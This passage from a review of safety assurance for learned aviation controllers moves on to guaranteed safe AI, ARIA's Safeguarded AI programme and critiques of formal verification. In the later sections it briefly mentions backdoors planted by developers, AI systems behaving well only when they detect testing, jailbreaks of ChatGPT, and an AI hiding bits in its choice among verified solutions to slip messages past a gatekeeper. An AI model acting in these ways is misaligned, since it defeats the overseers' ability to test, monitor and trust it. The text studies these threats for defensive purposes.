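Some simulators are too slow even for 50,000 runs. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) adapts Bayesian optimisation to estimate failure probability in such cases. A statistical model, called a surrogate, predicts whether an untried input will cause a failure. Each round simulates three new inputs: one where the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one from the predicted failure region. The first two choices also favour inputs that are likely in operation, though less so as the search goes on. The third is drawn at random, weighted by how likely each input is in operation.

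For a system that always gives the same result for the same input, the surrogate then replaces the simulator. With $g(x_j) = 1$ wherever it predicts failure on a fine grid of inputs $x_j$, the estimate is

$$\hat P_F = \frac{\sum_j p(x_j)\, g(x_j)}{\sum_j p(x_j)}.$$

The main test case was a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during an automatic landing. The search varied the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator, and an image counted as a failure if the network missed the runway. Of 999 simulated images, 571 were failures, and the estimated failure probability was 0.58%. Plain simulation would have produced about six failures in 999 runs, giving an error of roughly 40%, and would have needed about 17,000 runs to reduce the error to 10%.

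The runway detector's true failure rate is unknown, but on three artificial problems with known answers, the estimates were within 1% after 999 runs. Moss and colleagues also tried leaving out parts of the search on a problem with two failure regions. With 90 runs, refining the boundary alone gave an error of 94%, because the search concentrated on one region. Using all three kinds of input gave an error of 3.6%, and exploring uncertain inputs alone gave 4.4%, so most of the accuracy in this test came from exploration.

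The small number of runs depends on having few inputs. With 500 grid points per axis, two inputs need 250,000 predictions, but six would need more than $10^{16}$, so a problem with that many inputs would need another way of drawing samples. The 0.58% is a probability per image, not per landing, and a landing system may recover from one missed image.

### A proposal for statistical certificates

Levy and Perl want regulators to require an upper bound on the failure rate before an AI system goes into use. An authority would set an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and a range of input variations $\varepsilon$, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer would then test the system as a black box, using two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA.

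RoMA takes an image that the network classifies correctly, adds random variations within $\varepsilon$, and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, RoMA calculates how often they would exceed a chosen limit. gRoMA averages the results over $n$ images and adds a margin $t$ from Hoeffding's inequality,

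$$\Pr\bigl(P \ge \hat P + t\bigr) \le e^{-2nt^2},$$

where $P$ is the true average and $\hat P$ the measured one. The system passes if $\hat P + t$ is at most $\delta$.

Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate the necessary $n$ in advance. For their own target of $\delta = 10^{-9}$, at 99% confidence, $n$ has to be at least $\ln(100)/(2\times10^{-18})$, or about $2\times10^{18}$ images. By comparison, 4.6 billion plain runs without a failure would support the same limit. The gap arises because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread of results, while a quantity that is nearly always close to zero varies very little. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is conservative.

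The certificate assumes that the scores are normally distributed, but a test of normality on a thousand samples can't confirm this for the part of the curve that the certificate depends on. A one-in-a-billion tail of a normal distribution begins six standard deviations from the mean, and a thousand samples seldom include anything much beyond three. If the scores fail the test, the options are to narrow $\varepsilon$ or count every case.

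So far, RoMA has been tested on probabilities much larger than $10^{-9}$. On ACAS Xu networks, it came within 1% of the exact answer in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. On a language model given text with random typing errors, RoMA estimated 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%, even though the scores weren't normally distributed. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small, but it is still 1.7 million times larger than $10^{-9}$.

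The proposal outlines how the method would apply to an emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians, but it gives no measured failure rate. It also compares a probability per image with a limit per operating hour, although a camera taking 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. gRoMA starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so it would not count a missed pedestrian in a clear image as a failure.

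### Errors in the simulator and the encounter model

Every estimate in this section relies on $p$ and on a simulator that reproduces what the vehicle would do. If either is wrong, the estimated failure rate will be wrong too, and more runs will not reveal the error. Estimates of rare failures are especially sensitive to such errors. In the three-step example, suppose the real disturbances are 10% larger than the model assumes. The chance that they add up to three or more rises from 4.2% to 5.8%. The chance that they add up to nine or more becomes 11 times higher, a far larger difference than a statistical error of 10%.

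Assumptions about other aircraft matter just as much. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots respond. For new types of aircraft, there may be too little data to fit an encounter model, so designers rely on expert judgement. Moss and colleagues likewise warn that their runway figure depends largely on the operating model, for which they chose the spread of glide slope angles.

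Data from real flights can help correct the models. During the development of ACAS Xa, two test campaigns flew 279 scripted encounters, and engineers used the data to update the simulator. A nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations then led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking software. But even if the 279 encounters had been independent and representative, and none had led to a near mid-air collision (NMAC), they would only support an NMAC rate below about 1%. Test crews also have to keep the aircraft safely apart, so these flights provide the least data for checking the simulator in the close encounters where failures happen.

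Monitoring after deployment provides much more data. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they advise a manoeuvre, and regulators and researchers collect these reports to look for faults. They are far more common than collisions, so researchers can use them to check fairly quickly whether an encounter model has the wrong mix of traffic. If it does, engineers can replace $p$ in the importance weights and reuse the old simulations, as long as $q$ covered the newly important encounters. If the simulator's physics is wrong, they have to run the simulations again.

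Flight hours accumulate too slowly for accident counts to replace the simulations. Supporting a rate of one collision per billion hours requires three billion hours without a collision. The world's jet airliners fly about 75 million hours a year, so this would take 40 years.

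## Run-time safeguards and certification

Accident data take decades to accumulate, and a simulator may leave out something that happens in flight. Engineers therefore also equip the vehicle with safeguards that check the learned controller while it operates and override it when necessary. The safety proof then has to cover only the safeguard, which can be much simpler than the network.

### A backup and a switch

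In the Simplex architecture, an unverified learned controller normally steers the vehicle, a simple verified controller serves as a backup, and a switch selects between them. The switch has to hand control to the backup while the backup can still keep the vehicle safe, so checking only whether the vehicle is safe now isn't enough.

A drone flying towards a wall at 10 m/s needs 10 m to stop if its backup controller can brake at 5 m/s². But if the switch takes 0.2 seconds to detect the problem and hand over control, and the network accelerates the drone at 5 m/s² in the meantime, the drone travels 2.1 m and reaches 11 m/s before it starts braking. It then needs 12.1 m to stop, so the switch has to act when the wall is still at least 14.2 m away.

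In general, the backup must be able to recover from every state the vehicle could reach before the next handover, whatever the network commands. Engineers can check this by reachability analysis without analysing the network, because the calculation covers every command the vehicle can carry out. The network can therefore be any size, and engineers can retrain it without repeating the proof.

The automatic ground collision avoidance system already used on some fighter jets predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain and, if it predicts a crash, takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The drawback of switching fully to a backup controller like this is that the vehicle abandons whatever it was doing. It can also start to alternate between the two controllers, so designers usually require a larger safety margin for handing control back than for taking it away.

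### Changing the command as little as possible

A safety filter modifies the network's command only as far as safety requires. One common type uses a control barrier function $h$, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter enforces a barrier condition on each command as it comes, whereas a barrier certificate proves the condition in advance for a fixed controller. With $u_{NN}$ for the network's command, the filter sends

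$$u = \arg\min_{u'} \; |u' - u_{NN}|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x, u') \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

Take a vehicle at distance $x$ from an obstacle that must stay at least 1 m away. The command is its speed, so $dx/dt = u$, and a negative command moves it closer. With $h = x - 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the condition becomes $u \ge -0.5(x-1)$:

| Distance | Lowest command allowed | If the network requests −2 | If the network requests −0.3 |
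|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −0.3 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network keeps outputting −2, the distance follows $1 + 2e^{-0.5t}$, which approaches 1 m but never reaches it. A larger $\alpha$ makes the filter intervene later. With $\alpha = 2$, an output of −2 would pass unchanged until the vehicle was 2 m away.

The example assumes the filter updates its command continuously. If a slow computer held the command of −1 for three seconds, the vehicle would go from 3 m to 0 m and hit the obstacle. The example also assumes the vehicle can change speed instantly. A real drone controls its acceleration, so $h$ must also allow for the braking distance. With limited brakes or engines, it can be hard to find a function $h$ for which an acceptable command always exists.

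### Flight tests on an F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid having to find $h$ in advance by combining a filter with a backup manoeuvre. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates what would happen if the aircraft started the backup manoeuvre now. Let $\varphi(\theta)$ be the predicted state after $\theta$ seconds of the manoeuvre, $h$ the margin to the limits, and $h_b$ a function that is nonnegative only in states where the backup is known to keep the aircraft safe. The remaining margin is

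$$h_I = \min\Bigl\{\, h_b(\varphi(T)),\; \min_{0 \le \theta \le T} h(\varphi(\theta)) \Bigr\}.$$

As long as $h_I$ is not negative, the aircraft can still escape. Guardrails then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{pilot} + \lambda\, u_{backup}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\, h_I)}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, for example, the backup's share is 5% at a margin of 3 and 90% at a margin of 0.1. Mixing in the backup's command takes less computation than searching for the closest safe command, which is useful for aircraft because they have many state variables. But near a limit, mixing can also change a command that was already safe.

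The team tested Guardrails in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The backup manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees. Over five flights and 14 tests, the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits:

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load of 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
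| Altitude of 18,700 to 22,700 ft | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | Both held, with mild bouncing near the limits |
| Geofence (a virtual wall) | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the wall and stayed inside |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both at once in a descent | Both held |
| Geofence, floor and load together | Attacked the limits repeatedly for 10 minutes | Geofence and floor held, with slight load overshoots |

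Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests and describe the load overshoots as minor violations. Their proof rules out such overshoots, but only for a simplified aircraft with eight state variables, no wind and actuators that respond with a simple lag. The real actuators behave in a more complicated way. The load limit was also the weakest test of the theory, because Guardrails enforced it only by capping the commanded load. A stricter cap or a better actuator model could remove the overshoots.

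The bouncing occurred because the pilot's and the backup's commands opposed each other as $\lambda$ rose and fell. Giving the backup more control would reduce it, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some authority. Guardrails also intervened fairly far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests.

Fourteen successes are too few to give a useful estimate of the failure rate. Even if the tests had been a random sample, they would only show that the rate is below about 19%, at 95% confidence. All of them used a human pilot, so flight tests have not yet shown how well the filter works with a network that changes its commands in ways no pilot would. Avoiding other aircraft is left for future work, and is harder than enforcing a geofence because another aircraft can move into the path of the backup manoeuvre.

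### Storing the network's mistakes

Collision avoidance networks allow another safeguard, called a safety net, because the table they approximate gives the right answer for every grid point. Designers can run the network at all of these points and store the ones where its advisory is wrong. In flight, the system rounds the current state to the nearest grid point. If that point is a stored exception, the system uses the table's advisory. Otherwise, it uses the network's.

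*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* built safety nets for HCAS, which commands turns, and VCAS, which commands climbs and descents. The last row of this table is for comparison and follows from the number of grid points:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
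| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Total | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |
| Plain table with one byte per grid point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. Larger ones gave less consistent results and did not reduce the average number of stored exceptions. Training small VCAS networks to pick only the best advisory, without reproducing the scores, cut the typical number of exceptions by at least a factor of ten. Both safety nets fit into a current flight management computer with 512 MB of memory, and each decision takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation.

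The study compares these sizes with the 4 GiB that a table for ACAS X needs, but that table covers far more situations. HCAS, for instance, fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 ft/s. For the situations that HCAS and VCAS cover, a plain list of the best advisories would be smaller than either safety net. The VCAS safety net is larger mainly because each exception takes up about 280 bytes. The study estimates that 17 bytes would be enough, which would shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, less than the plain list. At 17 bytes each, the exceptions must stay below about 6% of the grid points for the method to save memory, and lower still once the networks are counted.

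It is unclear whether this would work for the full ACAS Xu. According to the study, each part of the table that one network would replace has about 1.2 billion states, over 20,000 times as many as in HCAS. Dropping the scores also causes difficulty because ACAS X averages them over several possible states and adds online costs to them. A network trained only to pick the best advisory doesn't provide meaningful scores for this.

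The guarantee that a safety net matches the table also holds only at the table's grid points. Between them, the safety net uses the nearest point's advisory, while ACAS X interpolates between neighbouring scores. Damour and colleagues, who introduced safety nets in 2021, used a verifier to prove agreement over whole boxes of states, but only at one pair of speeds and with vertical separation already lost. Matching the table does not prove that the system is safe, because the safety net reproduces the table's mistakes.

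### When the safeguard itself fails

A filter depends on its estimate of the state. If the sensor in the obstacle example overestimates the distance by 0.5 m, the filter lets the vehicle get as close as 0.5 m, although the limit is 1 m. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 0.5 m, they can use $h = \hat x - 1.5$, where $\hat x$ is the measured distance, so that the true distance never falls below 1 m. However, the vehicle will then stop 2 m away if the sensor underestimates the distance by 0.5 m.

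This correction requires a reliable limit on the error. The network, switch and backup often share the same sensors, so one bad measurement can cause errors in all three. Checking against an independent source helps. For example, many aircraft broadcast their satellite position, but a collision avoidance system has to confirm that position by interrogating the aircraft's transponder before relying on it. Katz and colleagues also note that TCAS withholds its advisories when an intruder's track is highly uncertain. This prevents some bad manoeuvres but leaves the aircraft without protection from that intruder.

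An out-of-distribution monitor checks for inputs unlike the data on which the network was trained. A simple version records the activity inside the network on ordinary images, measures how far the activity on a new image is from the average, and raises an alarm above a threshold. If 1% of ordinary images exceed the threshold, a camera that takes 30 images a second will cause a false alarm about every three seconds. Reducing this to one false alarm an hour would require a threshold that only one in 108,000 ordinary images exceeds, which would also let more unusual images through. Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms but uses up time that the backup may need.

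A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs can also raise a false alarm when the network handles an unusual image correctly, and it can miss a failure on a familiar one. It would probably have missed the bad advisories from the ACAS Xu networks, which occurred within the range of states used in training.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback it triggers. A taxiing aircraft can simply stop, whereas a needless turn in flight may create a conflict with a third aircraft. TCAS issues many unnecessary alerts around busy airports, which can distract pilots.

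Sometimes the backup has no safe option. Katz and colleagues describe an aircraft with intruders at equal distances on its left and right. Turning either way could be equally bad, so ACAS X advises no manoeuvre. An aircraft can't stop and wait as a car can. A jet at 800 ft/s that banks at 60 degrees turns with a radius of about 11,500 ft, so a 180-degree turn moves it 23,000 ft to the side. In a corridor 20,000 ft wide, a filter that uses this turn as its backup would intervene even if the jet could safely fly straight. Adding more backup manoeuvres reduces the problem, but each needs its own proof.

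### How ACAS X won acceptance

Aviation authorities approve a new system together with its installation and the procedures for using it. For ACAS X, the designers first spent 15 months alternately simulating the system and adjusting its logic. They regularly reported the results to committees of two standards organisations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. The committees include regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and pilots' and controllers' unions. Others in the field often evaluated the system independently.

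Once the members agreed, RTCA and EUROCAE published standards for the airliner version in 2018 and for ACAS Xu in 2020. The standards specify the required performance and tests and include the decision logic as computer code. The scripted flights and the nine-month operational evaluation had exposed faults that the simulations missed.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then issued an order on how to build compliant equipment. A manufacturer still has to show that its equipment is safe on a particular type of aircraft. Under separate rules, a pilot must follow a collision avoidance advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and the controller must stop giving separation instructions once the pilot reports an advisory. These rules address the kind of conflict that contributed to the Überlingen collision.

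This history is encouraging for learned components, because regulators accepted a table that an optimiser had produced and that nobody could review as a list of rules. They relied on simulated encounters and flight tests as evidence that its advisories were good. But the table is easier to check than a network, because it is a fixed list of numbers that every manufacturer receives, and a test can compare any entry with the standard.

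### Tracing code to requirements

Under aviation software rules, engineers should derive software requirements from the system's requirements, write code for each one and trace every part of the code back to the requirement it fulfils. Tests have to cover the requirements and exercise the code. A neural network's code is a short program that multiplies and adds numbers, so a few tests may run every line without revealing much about the network's advisories, which depend on the trained parameters. No single parameter corresponds to a requirement such as "turn away from a fast intruder".

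*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, reviewed the existing standards for such conflicts and set out what a new one would need. The committee behind it combines an SAE group with EUROCAE's working group on AI. For the networks described here, specifying the correct output in advance is a harder problem than non-determinism. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, but once training ends, a network on fixed hardware can give the same output for the same input every time.

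Existing certification rules can work for less critical functions. Researchers have shown that a network for recognising runway signs could meet them at level C, the middle of five levels of criticality. The usual methods of checking software are insufficient for collision prevention, which is more critical.

A safety net avoids the tracing problem by making the table the requirement. Running the network at every grid point and storing the exceptions then checks the requirement completely. In 2022 Gabreau and colleagues used this idea in an assurance case for a version of ACAS Xu that combines networks with a table. They wrote it in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a main claim into smaller claims and connects each to its evidence.

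For a safety net like those for HCAS and VCAS, the main claim would be that the system always gives an acceptable advisory. It would depend on at least four smaller ones:

- the table's advisories are good enough, which simulations and flight tests support
- the combined system matches the table at every grid point, which the exhaustive comparison shows
- rounding a state to the nearest grid point does no serious harm
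- the aircraft's computer gives the same results as the computer used for the comparison.

The second claim has by far the strongest evidence. An assurance case shows such differences in evidence, but a reviewer still has to notice if a necessary claim is missing. The approach also doesn't work for a camera network like TaxiNet, because no table lists the right answer for every image. Engineers have much less need for a network when such a table exists.

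### The rules in 2026

In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build the framework into the regulations for each field of aviation.

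EASA's more detailed technical guidance is in its concept paper, whose second issue dates from 2024. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft third issue, open for comment until 12 August, that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a person may not be present during the operation. This addition matters for unmanned aircraft because the earlier guidance covers networks that only advise a pilot, not those that manoeuvre a drone with little or no human intervention.

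The planned standard for developing and checking learned components is called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's page gave a target of 31 December 2026. The 2026 safety net study still calls it forthcoming.

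In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA takes the opposite approach and starts with individual applications. It agrees with each applicant on the evidence needed for that case, and broader standards are to follow. A company can therefore start before the general rules exist, but it can't know in advance exactly what the FAA will ask for.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) lists the kinds of evidence it expects but doesn't prescribe particular tools. The methods in the middle column are therefore an interpretation:

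| Evidence EASA expects | Methods that could contribute | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The network meets its requirements and is robust | Network verifiers, safety nets | Someone has to write the requirements and define the possible inputs |
| Validation covers abnormal and edge cases | Falsification, adaptive stress testing | Finding no failure doesn't prove that there are none |
| Performance carries over to new data | Statistical bounds | The data must represent real operation |
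| A link to the aircraft's safety assessment | Closed-loop proofs, failure-rate estimates | The results depend on the model of the environment |
| Monitoring after deployment | Out-of-distribution monitors, reports of alerts | Some failures look like normal operation |

EASA acknowledges in its guidance that bounds from statistical learning theory are usually too loose for large networks, and it considers statistical testing alone insufficient. The safety net study argues that an exhaustive comparison satisfies several of EASA's objectives, including the one on new data. This is the researchers' own assessment, and it holds only if the regulator accepts the grid as a complete description of the inputs.

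EASA also distinguishes between AI tools whose results someone else fully checks and tools whose results engineers rely on without that check. The first kind may need no approval of its own, while the second needs approval in proportion to the risk. By this standard, engineers could use a language model to search for failures, as GLLMPro does, because they can replay every counterexample. They would need much better grounds to rely on a search that found none.

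## What carries over to the wider field of AI safety

The most ambitious attempt to extend these methods beyond vehicles is guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals for giving any AI system, including those more capable than people, mathematical safety guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the idea and sets out a research agenda. Its 17 authors include Sanjit Seshia, who helped write Berkeley's Verified AI agenda, and Clark Barrett of the Stanford centre, so the proposal comes partly from people who built tools for smaller systems.

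Dalrymple and colleagues start from the weaknesses of testing. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could plant a backdoor that testers have practically no chance of finding unless they know its trigger. A capable system might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then. Dalrymple and colleagues want theory to make AI safer, as it made bridges safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. However, bridge engineers had good physical models of steel and loads, and nobody has a comparable theory of how people respond to an AI's advice.

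### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system needs three components. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, the safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. These correspond to the environment $E$, the requirement $\Phi$ and the proof procedure behind the claim $S \parallel E \models \Phi$:

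| | Drone collision avoidance | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| System $S$ | 45 small networks and the rules for using them | A model with billions of parameters, or a single output from it |
| World model $E$ | How the intruder may move, how large sensor errors may be | Everything the output could affect, including how people react |
| Specification $\Phi$ | No NMAC | A limit on the probability of serious harm, for example |
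| Verifier | Reachability analysis or a certificate | Any method that yields a proof or a sound limit on the probability |

The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate of such a limit that approaches the correct value as computing time grows. It doesn't have to be a proof that failure is impossible.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers range from level 0 to 10, and a strong guarantee needs at least level 8. Falsification would rank at about level 4 and a reachability proof at level 9. World models range from level 0 to 5, and a trained black-box simulator is at level 1. The taxiing proof by Katz and colleagues would therefore combine a level 9 verifier with a level 1 world model, and the weaker component limits the guarantee.

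Even a small chance of error in the world model matters over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that the verifier proves safe for $n$ steps stays safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and one step per second, this gives 94% for a minute but only 2.7% for an hour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

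### What changes with a general-purpose model

A collision avoidance system chooses from a short list of advisories, and two distances define its failures. Failure is harder to define for a chatbot, because it can write almost anything and the effect depends on who reads it and what they do next. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. To formalise it, engineers would need a world model detailed enough to predict what happens when someone follows the advice. They could instead forbid advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

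A simpler measure can stand in for harm, but it may stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Near mid-air collisions (NMACs) are a safe stand-in for collisions, because a controller that prevents every NMAC also prevents every collision. Nobody has found a comparable measure that covers all harmful advice.

People are also part of the environment. Dalrymple and colleagues propose describing human behaviour as a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities, so the verifier has to cover them all. This keeps the world model readable, but it brings back the problem of the intruder that is free to do anything, because hardly any useful answer is safe if a user might do anything with it.

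Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac approach the same difficulty from control theory in *Human-AI Safety* (2024). They argue that developers can't judge a generative model's outputs in isolation, because the consequences depend on how people respond over time. In the control loop, the command $u_t$ would be a message, the state $x_t$ would include the user's knowledge and circumstances, and $f$ would describe how both change. A harmless reply could then be one step towards a bad outcome, just as a single "clear of conflict" advisory can be. This describes the problem better than a list of forbidden sentences does, but engineers have no equations for how a person reacts that are as accurate as those for how an aircraft turns.

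### The case against

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software would not fail because of bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

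Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are much harder to model than a landing. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had earlier proposed DNA synthesis machines that provably can't produce dangerous DNA. Dickson says that predicting precisely how a new virus affects a person would take a simulation of the whole body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the body's starting conditions would also be hard. Google researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped about a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain would need over a million petabytes.

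Some harms are also hard to define formally. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone posts it with the wrong context, so a specification that only requires statements and images to be authentic would not rule out all misinformation.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verifiers to handle usefully. A model with three billion parameters would be over 200,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network. He also argues that using a world model still leaves someone to show that it matches reality, and he would rather spend that time working out directly what could go wrong. He likes formal verification and wants it to be part of a larger effort, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

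A world model learned from data can predict well and still be unsafe to plan with. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 163 works on the safety of such models and point out that a planner can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model wrongly rates one plan in 10,000 as both safe and exceptionally good. A random check of 100 plans would probably miss the error, but a planner comparing a million plans would encounter about 100 such errors and rank those plans above the sound ones.

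Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system can be dangerous on a large scale only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This is a weak point in their argument. Such a system would show that good predictions are possible, but a verifier has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. The predictions could also come from a network that nobody can inspect.

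They are more convincing when they say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

### Verifying a guard or an output

The objection about size is much weaker if nobody tries to prove anything about the large model. In the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI system proposes an output instead of acting on the world directly, and the verifier approves or rejects it. The proof covers only that output, so the network can be any size.

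Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, develops this reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Her main example is a version of the Simplex architecture in which the guard checks that the backup could still recover the system over at least the next two steps. The guard repeats this check as long as the system runs, which also answers the complaint that guarantees cover only short periods.

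Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby reach a similar conclusion in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Engineers of critical systems traditionally expect to understand each critical component almost completely, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for learned components. They therefore want to rely on these components as little as possible and to guard them with simpler systems, some built by conventional methods. But they acknowledge that a guard for a car or robot often needs machine learning itself to perceive its surroundings. They recommend several layers of defence and a variety of components, so that one error is less likely to defeat every layer.

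The benefit of such variety depends on whether the components fail independently. If a controller and its guard each miss a danger once in a thousand cases, and their failures are independent, both would miss it once in a million. If both rely on the same faulty camera, both could miss it as often as once in a thousand.

A guard for a general-purpose model also needs a safe fallback. A drone can brake or turn back, and a verifier can reject a piece of code before anyone runs it. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but the guard has to recognise a harmful answer before anyone reads it, because nobody can take it back afterwards. Ammann concedes that guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots because natural language is too open a domain. She thinks it suits fields with well-understood science and little chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

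An output can also pass every check and still contain a hidden message. If 1,024 solutions satisfy the specification, an AI system could convey 10 bits of information through its choice among them, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Ammann proposes proving as well that the solution is unique, so that the system can convey only one bit, by either giving the answer or declining. Most engineering problems have many acceptable solutions, so designers might instead have to limit how much information the choice can carry.

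### Can a cautious model be good enough?

Ammann answers the objection about modelling with overapproximation, the method that reachability analysis uses for sets of states. A model can be correct without being exact. For example, it might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If that is always true and 50 degrees is safe, nobody needs to know the actual temperature or the complete starting conditions.

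She applies this to viruses. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, a program would compare every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair could let it in. The simulation would cover a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This makes the problem far smaller, but it narrows the requirement. The check covers infection but not DNA that someone inserts directly into human cells, which Dickson also mentions. The check also needs trustworthy predictions of how proteins interact. Dalrymple and colleagues give a more modest example, a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Engineers could specify that requirement with a list of forbidden sequences, but the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

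A guarantee holds only while its assumptions do, and a run-time monitor can check some of them. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is therefore wrong to say that monitoring would be pointless if a guarantee really existed. The commenter also calls the idea of useful overapproximations "risible", but whether they exist depends on the application. The proofs for HorizontalCAS show that they exist for some aircraft encounters, though those proofs failed when the researchers allowed slightly more variation in the turn rates. Models that include people would need to allow far more variation.

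Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, or the chatbot they are using online. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. Buyers would then have to trust the hardware, so this mostly shifts the need for inspection to the hardware.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the largest practical attempt at guaranteed safe AI described here. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, and runs until the end of 2027. It originally had three parts. The first would develop mathematical languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. The second would give £18 million to a non-profit organisation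 to develop the machine learning. The third would use the resulting "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks other AI systems' work, in applications such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

ARIA paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals for the £18 million, then cancelled the machine learning strand. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the capabilities the programme needed would soon appear anyway, so a dedicated team was worth much less. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably select none of the applicants.

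ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools and widened their scope from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and systems with several AI agents. By May 2026, Ammann had become programme director. Ammann's new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, gives another reason for the change of plan. ARIA had hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verifiable gatekeepers, but timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI's effects, starting with cybersecurity.

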